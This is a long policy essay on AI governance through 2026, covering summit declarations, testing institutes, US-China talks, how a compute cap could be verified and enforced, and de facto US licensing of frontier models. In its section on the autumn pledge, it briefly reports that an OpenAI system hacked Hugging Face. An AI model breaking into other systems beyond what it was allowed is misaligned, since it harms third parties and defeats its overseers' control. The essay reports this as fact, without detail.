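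The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill a growing industry, while the British government complained that the statement was vague about global governance and avoided hard questions of national security. Refusing to sign a text that requires nothing usually reveals more than signing one. These refusals are hard to interpret, though, because the United States wanted less than the statement offered and Britain said it wanted more.

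A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration but did not soften its policy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

Kratsios then helped write the next agreement, the Carolina Principles, on which G20 ministers reached consensus in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) describes the principles as a call to invest in basic research, strengthen the path from laboratory to market and enable trusted adoption. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) adds that they favour existing rules for each industry and recommend new regulation only for novel problems. Gökkoyun (2026), in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*, reported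 that Kratsios assured ministers that adopting the principles would not mean harmonising their laws or standardising their regulators. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reported that a White House official said as the meeting opened that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

The Carolina Principles are therefore weak evidence that governments will not agree to a compute cap, which would need new rules and almost certainly a new body to check compliance. Counting the Principles as a seventh year of progress toward a cap would be a mistake. Between 2019 and 2026, the number of texts and signatories grew without adding to governments' duties.

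### What testers and scientists can see

Research cooperation has produced more than the declarations have. Bletchley led to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by about a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched a network of government AI testing institutes. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. In their first joint exercise, the institutes found that small differences in method could change a model's test results. An early agreement can give later negotiators this kind of knowledge, which they would need for any rule that depends on test results.

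The network itself has no access to models. Each institute sees only what developers agree to show it or what its own law lets it demand. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their major models before and after release, and the British institute has tested several companies' models before release. Both depend on the companies' consent. Only the EU can legally demand access, under its own AI Act. Institutes in countries without a leading developer mostly test models that anyone can obtain. The network's first joint exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights are free to download.

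Membership in the network gives no institute the right to enter a data centre or find out how much compute a developer has used. At the end of 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". Governments that disagree about limits can still agree about measurement. This is one reason the network has survived a change of American policy, and it is also why the network's survival is poor evidence that governments will agree on limits.

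The UN's scientific panel has even less access. Its 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, can read what companies publish but cannot require them to hand over anything. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 to summarise existing research once a year without recommending policies, and military uses of AI are outside its remit. Even so, the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2.

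Ozone negotiators had easier access to evidence than AI negotiators do. Scientists could measure ozone over Antarctica without DuPont's permission, and their results changed what governments and companies were willing to do. A few companies hold much of the comparable evidence about AI, such as what an unreleased model can do or how its developer trained it. An outside panel could warn of a danger only after someone with access disclosed it.

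### A binding treaty with wide exceptions

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a test of whether legal force makes an agreement deeper. Its parties must keep AI systems consistent with human rights, give people harmed by those systems a way to complain, set up effective oversight, and report to the other parties on what they have done.

The convention exempts most of what a compute cap would regulate. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. A company or an army could therefore train a model of any size before release without breaching the convention.

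Parties to the treaty must consider whether they need a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that they judge incompatible with human rights. A government that considers the question and decides against a ban has met this obligation. The treaty also lets parties choose how to treat private companies, a compromise with the United States and some other countries that had wanted it to cover only public bodies.

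So the negotiators made the convention binding and secured American and British signatures partly by requiring less of the countries that join. The convention may still change how a police force or a welfare office uses AI, and its regular meetings of parties could give later negotiators a forum. But it began as a human rights treaty in a European organisation that China does not belong to. To extend it to training compute, the parties would have to reverse its most important exceptions.

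### Shanghai, Washington and Shenzhen

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists the founders as China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve other Asian countries. China says the organisation will promote international cooperation and global governance in AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

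A permanent secretariat could eventually keep AI talks going between conferences, as UNEP did for ozone, but it could not bring about a compute cap without the United States. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they tracked, and China about 15 percent. Six weeks after the signing in Shanghai, the US government was lobbying the G20 against new oversight bodies. The United States and China, the two governments a cap would most need to include, disagree about whether AI should have an international institution.

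The United States and China have made more progress in direct talks with each other. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides kept controls on chip exports out of the talks. Those controls are the existing policy closest to a limit on compute.

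Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November. The Associated Press (carried by ABC News) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit and listed only these two AI measures. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, states that there was no binding agreement on AI. Trump said he would leave American regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

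The two governments used different terms for the subject of their talks. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI. The Chinese statement announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference is trivial in a press release, but in a treaty that limited one kind of system, the definition would decide which data centres had to comply.

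The channel also lacks working rules. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to reveal. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements in mid-November still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government that reported a dangerous failure in one of its own models would be admitting a weakness to its main rival, so the first real alert would be much better evidence of how far the two governments trust each other than the decision to set up the channel was.

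On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US-China dialogue to include sharing good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue carried no commitment to slow AI development.

The agreement in Shenzhen nine days later, on human involvement in military decisions, could be shallower than it first sounded. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying both that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Human commanders already order major military operations, so the second version would require almost nothing new. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi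 agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unsettled.

### What a compute cap would require

Three proposals show how far these talks are from a cap. The strictest, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would limit training and have a coalition led by the United States and China track chips and restrict some AI research. In 2025, Scholefield, Martin and Barten proposed a milder treaty that would require audits of developers above a compute threshold and let an international network of AI safety institutes pause their work if the risks were unacceptable. Finke assumes a cap like the one in the strictest draft and asks how it should end.

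Lower caps on computing power are harder to police. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which several governments would apply extra scrutiny, needs about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. A site of that size uses as much power as a small town and is hard to hide. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the draft treaty, needs only about 290 chips for the same period, which would fit in one large room. The draft therefore covers any cluster more powerful than 16 chips, a number that would take about five years to reach the cap.

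A fixed cap on compute also becomes less effective over time. Finke notes that it would not pause AI development, because developers would keep improving their algorithms and data. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. After about four and a half years at that pace, a developer limited to 10²⁴ FLOP could match performance that had once required 10²⁶. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap or, as Scher and colleagues propose, restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Checking what researchers are thinking about is much harder than counting chips, and a ban on some kinds of research would raise objections that a limit on hardware does not.

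To apply any numerical limit, the parties need to know who has the chips. Very few companies can make advanced ones, so a register could begin at the factories, but it would also have to cover the millions of chips already sold. American export policy may be making a register harder to compile. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own. He thinks those companies are many years behind. But the more chips China makes, the more a register would depend on Chinese factories opening their records.

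Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit set out one method in 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip would occasionally record a snapshot of the model in its memory. The owner would keep a log of every training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots matched the log and that no run exceeded the limit. They would not need to examine every chip. If a forbidden run used 1 percent of the chips on the register, and inspectors picked 300 at random, they would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that had taken part:

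*1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95*

If the run used only 0.1 percent of the chips, the chance would fall to 26 percent. It would be zero for unregistered chips, so inspections depend on complete tracking. The snapshots would also have to give inspectors convincing evidence without revealing the model itself, which may be among a country's most valuable secrets.

Penalties are the least developed part of the existing proposals, and Finke describes two possibilities. One is to respond as countries usually do to a broken treaty, with sanctions or a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. The other is for signatories to jointly hold the digital keys to each other's AI data centres, so that any of them could halt another's AI development by withholding its key.

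A government may cheat despite the threat of sanctions if it believes that a secret lead in AI will put it beyond punishment. Shared keys would solve this problem because withholding a key takes effect immediately. But they would also let each government shut down some of its rival's most important infrastructure, and it might do so in a dispute over trade or Taiwan. Finke assumes that no shared-key system will exist.

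### Agreeing how to stop

A government considering a cap on computing power will ask when it ends. Finke surveyed major agreements on arms control and the environment, including the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the ozone treaties, and found that none set conditions for dissolving the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mainly cover a single member that wants to leave. A permanent ban on biological weapons makes sense because nobody expects them to become safe or useful. But most supporters of a cap on AI want the benefits of AI eventually, and the parties give up more with each year that the cap lasts.

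Finke considers several ways to loosen a cap. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but the cap would end whether or not AI had become safer, and companies that expected it to lapse could spend the last year preparing for much larger training runs. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might disagree with it or resent giving it so much power over them. Finke recommends combining the two. The cap would last for a fixed period, while an organisation set up at the start defined the conditions for safely resuming development.

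Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The period is based on how fast a country outside the treaty might build a data centre large enough to catch up. The fastest completed example suggests this might take only about four months, and members would want to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. The notice period is shorter than in about 70 percent of the 86 agreements examined in earlier research. The Paris Agreement requires a year's notice, and even that did not stop the United States from leaving twice. A short notice period makes a cap easier to join but also weakens it, because each member knows that the others could be training larger models within months.

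The next table compares these requirements with what governments have already agreed.

| What a cap needs | What existing agreements supply |
|---|---|
| A threshold | A common unit, FLOP, and a rough consensus on when to look more closely, but no agreed limit |
| A register of chips | Nothing. American export controls create some records of sales, without Chinese cooperation |
| Inspections | Methods for testing models that companies choose to share, but no right to enter data centres |
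| Penalties | Nothing |
| Exit terms | Nothing for a cap, though older treaties offer models |
| A way to raise suspicions privately | The US-Chinese incident channel, if the two governments decide what it is for |

Most existing international cooperation on AI concerns how finished models behave. A cap on computing power concerns hardware, and progress in testing models does little to show who owns a chip or what it is running. Testing is more relevant to the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, in which AI safety institutes would do much of the oversight. The institutes' network would then need authority to stop a company's work, whereas today its members often need the companies' permission to examine their models.

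### Foundations or crisis deals

People who regard the existing bodies as foundations can point to the habits and staff these bodies create. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the September summit's emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized". The planned exchange on testing before release gives this view some support. When Bessent wanted a practical subject for the dialogue, the testing institutes had three years of work to draw on. The dialogue would therefore build on earlier cooperation, though so far the exchange is only planned.

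Leicht's objection that governments will not accept preventive limits that go against their incentives still fits the United States and China. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States would risk that lead by accepting a cap, and China would have reason to suspect that the cap was meant to keep it behind. The Straits Times reported that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The existing agreements do not change these incentives.

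Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis argued in a 2023 piece for Chatham House, a British think tank, that the nuclear model of governance would not work for AI. Their argument counts against the inspectorate that OpenAI's leaders had proposed the month before. One difficulty is that a trained model is a file its owner can copy, which makes it harder to account for than uranium, which inspectors can weigh. A compute cap partly avoids this difficulty by regulating chips, which are physical and scarce, but it does nothing about a powerful model that somebody has already trained and released.

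The events of 2026 only partly fit Leicht's expectation that deals follow crises. Alarm over Mythos came before the talks resumed and produced a channel and a dialogue, but the United States also tightened its chip controls in the same months. Either the alarm was too small to change what the two governments wanted, or a crisis can push rivals towards faster development as easily as towards limits.

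Leicht's view and the foundations view are also more compatible than they look. The partial test ban followed a crisis, but governments agreed on it quickly because a draft and the means of detection already existed. After a serious AI accident, governments in a hurry would use whatever was ready. The draft treaties exist, but there is no register of chips or tested way to inspect data centres, and another declaration of principles would not provide either.

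It is still unclear whether the early AI agreements will lead to a limit on compute. They were easy because governments only had to describe good behaviour, share research or talk, and because they left out chips, defence and unreleased models. Some of the people who built the technology expected an international inspectorate to follow. So far, more declarations, voluntary testing and an incident channel have followed, and the channel was probably created more because of alarm over one model than because of any summit text. The first joint acknowledgement of catastrophic risk is only three years old. Governments took 33 years to get from the partial nuclear test ban to a full one, so the lack of a compute cap in 2026 is weak evidence that none will come, although AI is changing much faster than nuclear weapons did.

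Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 leaders' summit in Miami. Bessent has said he approaches the meeting with "a very realistic point of view". AsiaOne expects the two leaders to take up the unfinished business of tariffs.

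## Licensing advanced AI: voluntary pledges, failed bills and government orders

A compute cap would need rival governments to accept limits together, but a country can license AI models on its own. In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, licensing had influential supporters as early as 2023. By the summer of 2026, the federal government was deciding when companies could release some of their most advanced models, although Congress had passed no licensing law and President Trump had just signed an order disclaiming any intention to create a licensing system.

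### What companies and senators wanted in 2023

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of developers who broke its safety rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed licensing the same month. In September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline for a law under which an independent body would issue the licences.

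Meanwhile, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, signed voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. Eight more, among them Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, according to the White House announcement reproduced by Longterm Wiki. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect model weights from theft, share information about risks and help people recognise AI-generated content. These promises were easy to make because the companies already did much of what they promised, nobody had the job of checking, and several of the commitments covered only future models more powerful than the best ones then available.

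*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) later scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the promises. The average score was 53 percent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, though a company with good security has reasons not to describe it.

Many people expected binding rules to follow soon. In the July text, the companies said they intended their commitments to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, talked of legislation within months. But even at Altman's hearing, IBM's witness opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

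The only binding federal measure that followed was much weaker than a licence. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Technology groups threatened to challenge the order, according to NOTUS, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

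### Computers for academics and models for testers

Two easier measures did better. One was a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, launched in January 2024 by the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research. It gives researchers access to government computers and to equipment and cloud services that companies donate. The donors gained goodwill and perhaps future customers, and nobody had to stop doing anything. The Trump administration kept the programme and supported it in its AI plan of July 2025.

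Even so, by the end of 2025 Congress had not passed a bill, introduced in July 2023, to make the programme permanent, although few people objected to it. Congress was passing very little AI legislation of any kind, so its failure to pass a licensing law is weaker evidence of opposition to licensing than it seems.

The other measure was testing, under agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made in August 2024 with the US Commerce Department's testing institute. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and later the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar reviews before release, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026).

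Testing is more relevant to licensing than academic computing is, because a licensing authority would have to judge models before release. But under these agreements, the developer decided whether to release a model, regardless of what the testers found.

### What lawmakers removed to get a law

With Congress stuck, states tried to write binding rules. California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, passed both houses of the legislature by large majorities. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Unlike a licensing bill, it would have let developers judge the risk themselves, without an official's approval, but the state could have sued them if they judged it badly.

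OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic, after winning some amendments, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. That was consistent with Altman's call for a federal licensing agency, but in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous". Endorsing a licence in general terms had required nothing of OpenAI in 2023, so a forecaster should have given more weight to its opposition to a weaker bill that imposed definite duties.

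Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models without considering whether people used them in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their June 2025 report emphasised transparency. Wiener drew on the report for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which still banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

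| Duty | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Veto | Law | Law |
| Main target | Models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Safety plan | Write it, publish it with redactions and follow it | Same | Same |
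| Dangerous models | Do not release them | No ban | No ban |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down fully before training starts | None | None |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Cloud providers | Identify customers who buy enough compute to train a covered model | None | None |
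| Largest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The duties that survived mostly require companies to disclose information. Lawmakers removed the duties that could have stopped a release or let an outsider check a company's claims, and they reduced the penalties. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to train, the cheapest it covered. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million.

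SB 53 is still a fairly good example of an easy agreement helping to produce a binding one. By 2025 most leading developers had published safety plans, partly because they had promised to at the Seoul summit. California made publishing a plan a legal duty and can fine a large developer that breaks its own plan. Lawmakers could require this without much opposition because companies were already doing it. For the same reason, the duty is shallow, and each company still chooses its own limits. The defeat of SB 1047 probably helped too, by making SB 53 look moderate.

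### From a voluntary order to a withdrawn model

At the start of 2026 Washington showed little sign of going further than the states. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, the model whose hacking ability also helped revive the US-Chinese talks. Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI in May but postponed the ceremony because he worried the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to Newsday. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final version cut the government review period from 90 days to 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry.

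Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government. The order specified that nothing in this part authorised a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

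Lawyers advising companies thought the order's framework could expand. Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but thought it built "significant institutional architecture". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) said the framework could provide a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

Ten days after the signing, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and its newly released public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable. Americans lost access as well. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export under the law, so a company that cannot check each user's nationality may have to withdraw a product from everyone. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

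On 26 June, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners. RANE (2026) says the federal government vetted these partners, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was taking part. The company objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", and Altman called the change "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

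### Whether this counts as licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in Lawfare. He makes the argument at more length in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one, because a programme is voluntary only in name if the government punishes companies that don't comply. Some on the right agree. An observer who had called the order a disguised licensing regime when Trump signed it wrote on 26 June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), that events had confirmed this.

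The main legal objection, made in Just Security, is that the president could not lawfully require licences without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. This is probably right about a general licensing requirement, but it gives companies limited protection. Export controls already rest on a statute, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may accept a twelve-day delay rather than sue.

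The American arrangement includes something close to the permission a licence requires, but no public rule. It covers release and access, and leaves companies free to train what they like. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration met its August deadline for the framework without disclosing the contents. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) found in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would leave out some models that anyone can download.

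A non-profit group, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents. On 30 October the government answered that all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, were exempt from disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records include a seven-page text of the framework dated 31 July. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, tighter control in Washington could leave testers in Britain and elsewhere with less access to models.

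Without published standards, a company cannot know in advance what would make a model acceptable, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats rivals equally. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the outcome the "worst version" of a licensing regime for this reason. A power that depends on one administration's discretion is also easier to reverse than a law, so it may not last.

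The European Union has taken almost the opposite approach. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of their training data and adopt a copyright policy. The act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose a "systemic risk". Their developers must notify the European Commission, test for serious risks and reduce them, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The last duty is not entirely clear. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the act defines a serious incident for AI systems, meaning complete products, but not for the models inside them.

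On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that has notified the Commission can still release its model without waiting for approval, so these powers are not licensing. The Commission can act after the release, under public rules.

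### Why Washington changed course

Washington repealed its one reporting rule in 2025 and kept a hands-off policy until the spring of 2026. If the pledges and testing agreements had been steadily leading towards licensing, policy should have tightened gradually after 2023. NOTUS dates the change of tone to Mythos, which alarmed intelligence officials and the cybersecurity industry because it was so good at finding software flaws.

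The voluntary framework cannot have led to the June interventions either, because the administration did not finish it until 31 July. Skadden reasonably expected that the framework might become a basis for stricter oversight, but the government intervened before finishing it, using export law.

Fear of Mythos probably encouraged some of the easy measures as well as the forced withdrawal. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to government testing in May, a month after Anthropic's announcement and a month before the export controls. A forecaster therefore can't infer from the order of events alone that the agreements led to the withdrawal.

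The order's division of labour is further evidence that security concerns mattered most. CAISSI's predecessors had been testing models since 2024, but Trump had the NSA decide which models to cover. The Commerce Department, where the testers worked, had only a consulting role in designing the system. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions.

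Earlier cooperation still made intervention easier. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and GPT-5.6's abilities before the launch, as part of what it called ongoing engagement, so the government could ask for a limited release before the public had the model. The White House has since drawn on the testers more directly. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on 12 October that three senior CAISSI officials would move there. By November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the centre were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The testing agreements therefore gave the government staff and early information, but outsiders learned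 less from the centre as the government relied on it more.

The government's feud with Anthropic may also have played a part. The Center for American Progress notes that the Defense Department had been fighting the company since February and trying to designate it a "supply chain risk", but concedes that the action against Mythos may still have been legitimate. Hostility to Anthropic could explain why the government gave it a formal order and OpenAI only a request, but not why it asked OpenAI to hold back a model at all. A general fear of what the newest models could do explains both actions.

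The pledges, hearings and state bills were evidence about whether companies and legislators would agree to binding rules. In June 2026 the executive branch needed neither group's agreement. Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster gave Congress a 4 percent chance of passing a licensing law by the end of 2026, gave an agency a 3 percent chance of requiring licences under existing law, and thought there was an 8 percent chance that a security scare would lead the White House to hold models back informally. If these were independent, the chance of at least one was:

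*1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.92 ≈ 0.14*

If she had watched only Congress, she would have expected far less government control than 14 percent implies. The wording of her question would also have mattered a great deal. In 2023, "Will Congress require licences for AI models?" and "Will the government stop a company from releasing a model?" sounded similar, but by July 2026 the government had stopped a release and Congress had still not required licences.

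### After the summer

Congress has begun to write rules. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the act would require risk plans, incident reports and independent audits. This would restore one of the duties California had dropped. A rival bill appeared the same day, and the two would give emergency authority over frontier models to different parts of the government (MINT Research, 2026).

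Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that by the end of September Congress was at an impasse and Trump still opposed legislation. Trump instead announced another voluntary pledge, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to monitor their models, prevent them from hacking other systems and hire outside auditors. The pledge followed a summer of AI security incidents, including one in which an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

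The new pledge improves on those of 2023 by including auditors, but TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* found no penalty for breaking it. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters, "It is that this is a start." Companies and officials had also expected the 2023 pledges to be a start. This time, two of the signatories had already held back models under government pressure, so the easy agreement came after the hard measure. Duball calls the new pledge a stopgap for federal legislation.

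## What separates the cases, and how to forecast from them

Most of the easy agreements came before any harder measure, unlike Trump's September pledge, so we can ask how often a harder measure followed, and why. In the table, "so far" means that governments had not reached the harder agreement by 2026.

| Early agreement | Harder agreement | Years between | Outcome | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
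| Ozone convention, 1985 | Binding cuts in CFCs | 2.5 | Agreed in 1987, later tightened to a phase-out | Few producers, replaceable chemicals, alarming evidence |
| Climate convention, 1992 | Binding limits on all the main emitters | 34 so far | Kyoto bound only some richer countries | Cost of replacing fossil fuels |
| Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 | Ban on all tests | 33 | Signed in 1996, not in force, widely observed | End of the Cold War |
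| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Chemical weapons ban with inspections | 21 | In force since 1997 | Gas attacks in the Iran-Iraq war, Soviet acceptance of inspections |
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Inspections for biological weapons | 54 so far | Talks collapsed in 2001 | Laboratories that are hard to inspect, American opposition |
| European recommendation on computer crime, 1989 | Cybercrime treaty | 12 | 82 parties | Shared interest in catching criminals |
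| Tighter landmine rules, 1996 | Ban on anti-personnel mines | 1.5 | 122 countries signed, without the largest military powers | Willing countries left a forum where any member could block them |
| Norms on state hacking, 2015 | Binding limits on state hacking | 11 so far | None | Gains from secret attacks |
| Principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | Treaty limiting them | 7 so far | Drafting of a text with no agreed legal status | American and Russian opposition |
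| OECD AI principles, 2019 | Compute cap | 7 so far | None | Rivalry over the lead in AI |
| American company pledges, 2023 | Licensing of advanced AI | 3 | Government held back models without a licensing law | Alarm over models' hacking ability |

A harder agreement followed in five of the eleven pairs, and licensing was partly achieved. That success rate of about 50 percent doesn't apply to a compute cap in the near future, because two of the five successes took more than twenty years. Only the ozone and landmine talks had succeeded within seven years of the early agreement, and the OECD principles are now seven years old.

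### Which features go with success

The outcomes of these agreements most closely match how much governments could gain by cheating. Few governments had much to gain from secretly making CFCs once companies sold substitutes, and most armies could fight without landmines. A government may lose a great deal if it stops hacking its rivals' power grids while they keep hacking its own. The gain from cheating can change over time. The nuclear powers wanted new warheads for most of the Cold War, but they signed a full test ban within five years of the Soviet collapse. The chemical weapons ban fits less well, since Iraq had just used such weapons to some effect, but inspections made cheating on the ban riskier.

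The need for intrusive verification is a weaker guide. The chemical weapons ban succeeded with the most intrusive inspections of any agreement in the table. Governments can estimate each other's carbon dioxide emissions fairly well from fuel statistics, but climate limits failed. The Carter administration and the Soviet Union settled most of their dispute over test inspections without getting a test ban. Verification problems can block an agreement, but solving them doesn't remove the other objections to it.

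Cheaper substitutes clearly helped with CFCs. They also helped with nuclear tests, which computer simulations partly replaced. But substitutes would be a problem for a compute cap, because better algorithms can replace compute and still produce the same capability and the same dangers.

Both the successes and the failures include cases where the losses fell mainly on a few organisations. DuPont could sell the replacement for the product it gave up, and the American weapons laboratories got new work in place of their tests, but nobody made coal companies a comparable offer. A licensing requirement might even benefit a large AI developer if it kept smaller competitors out, whereas a compute cap would reduce the value of the data centres the developer had just built.

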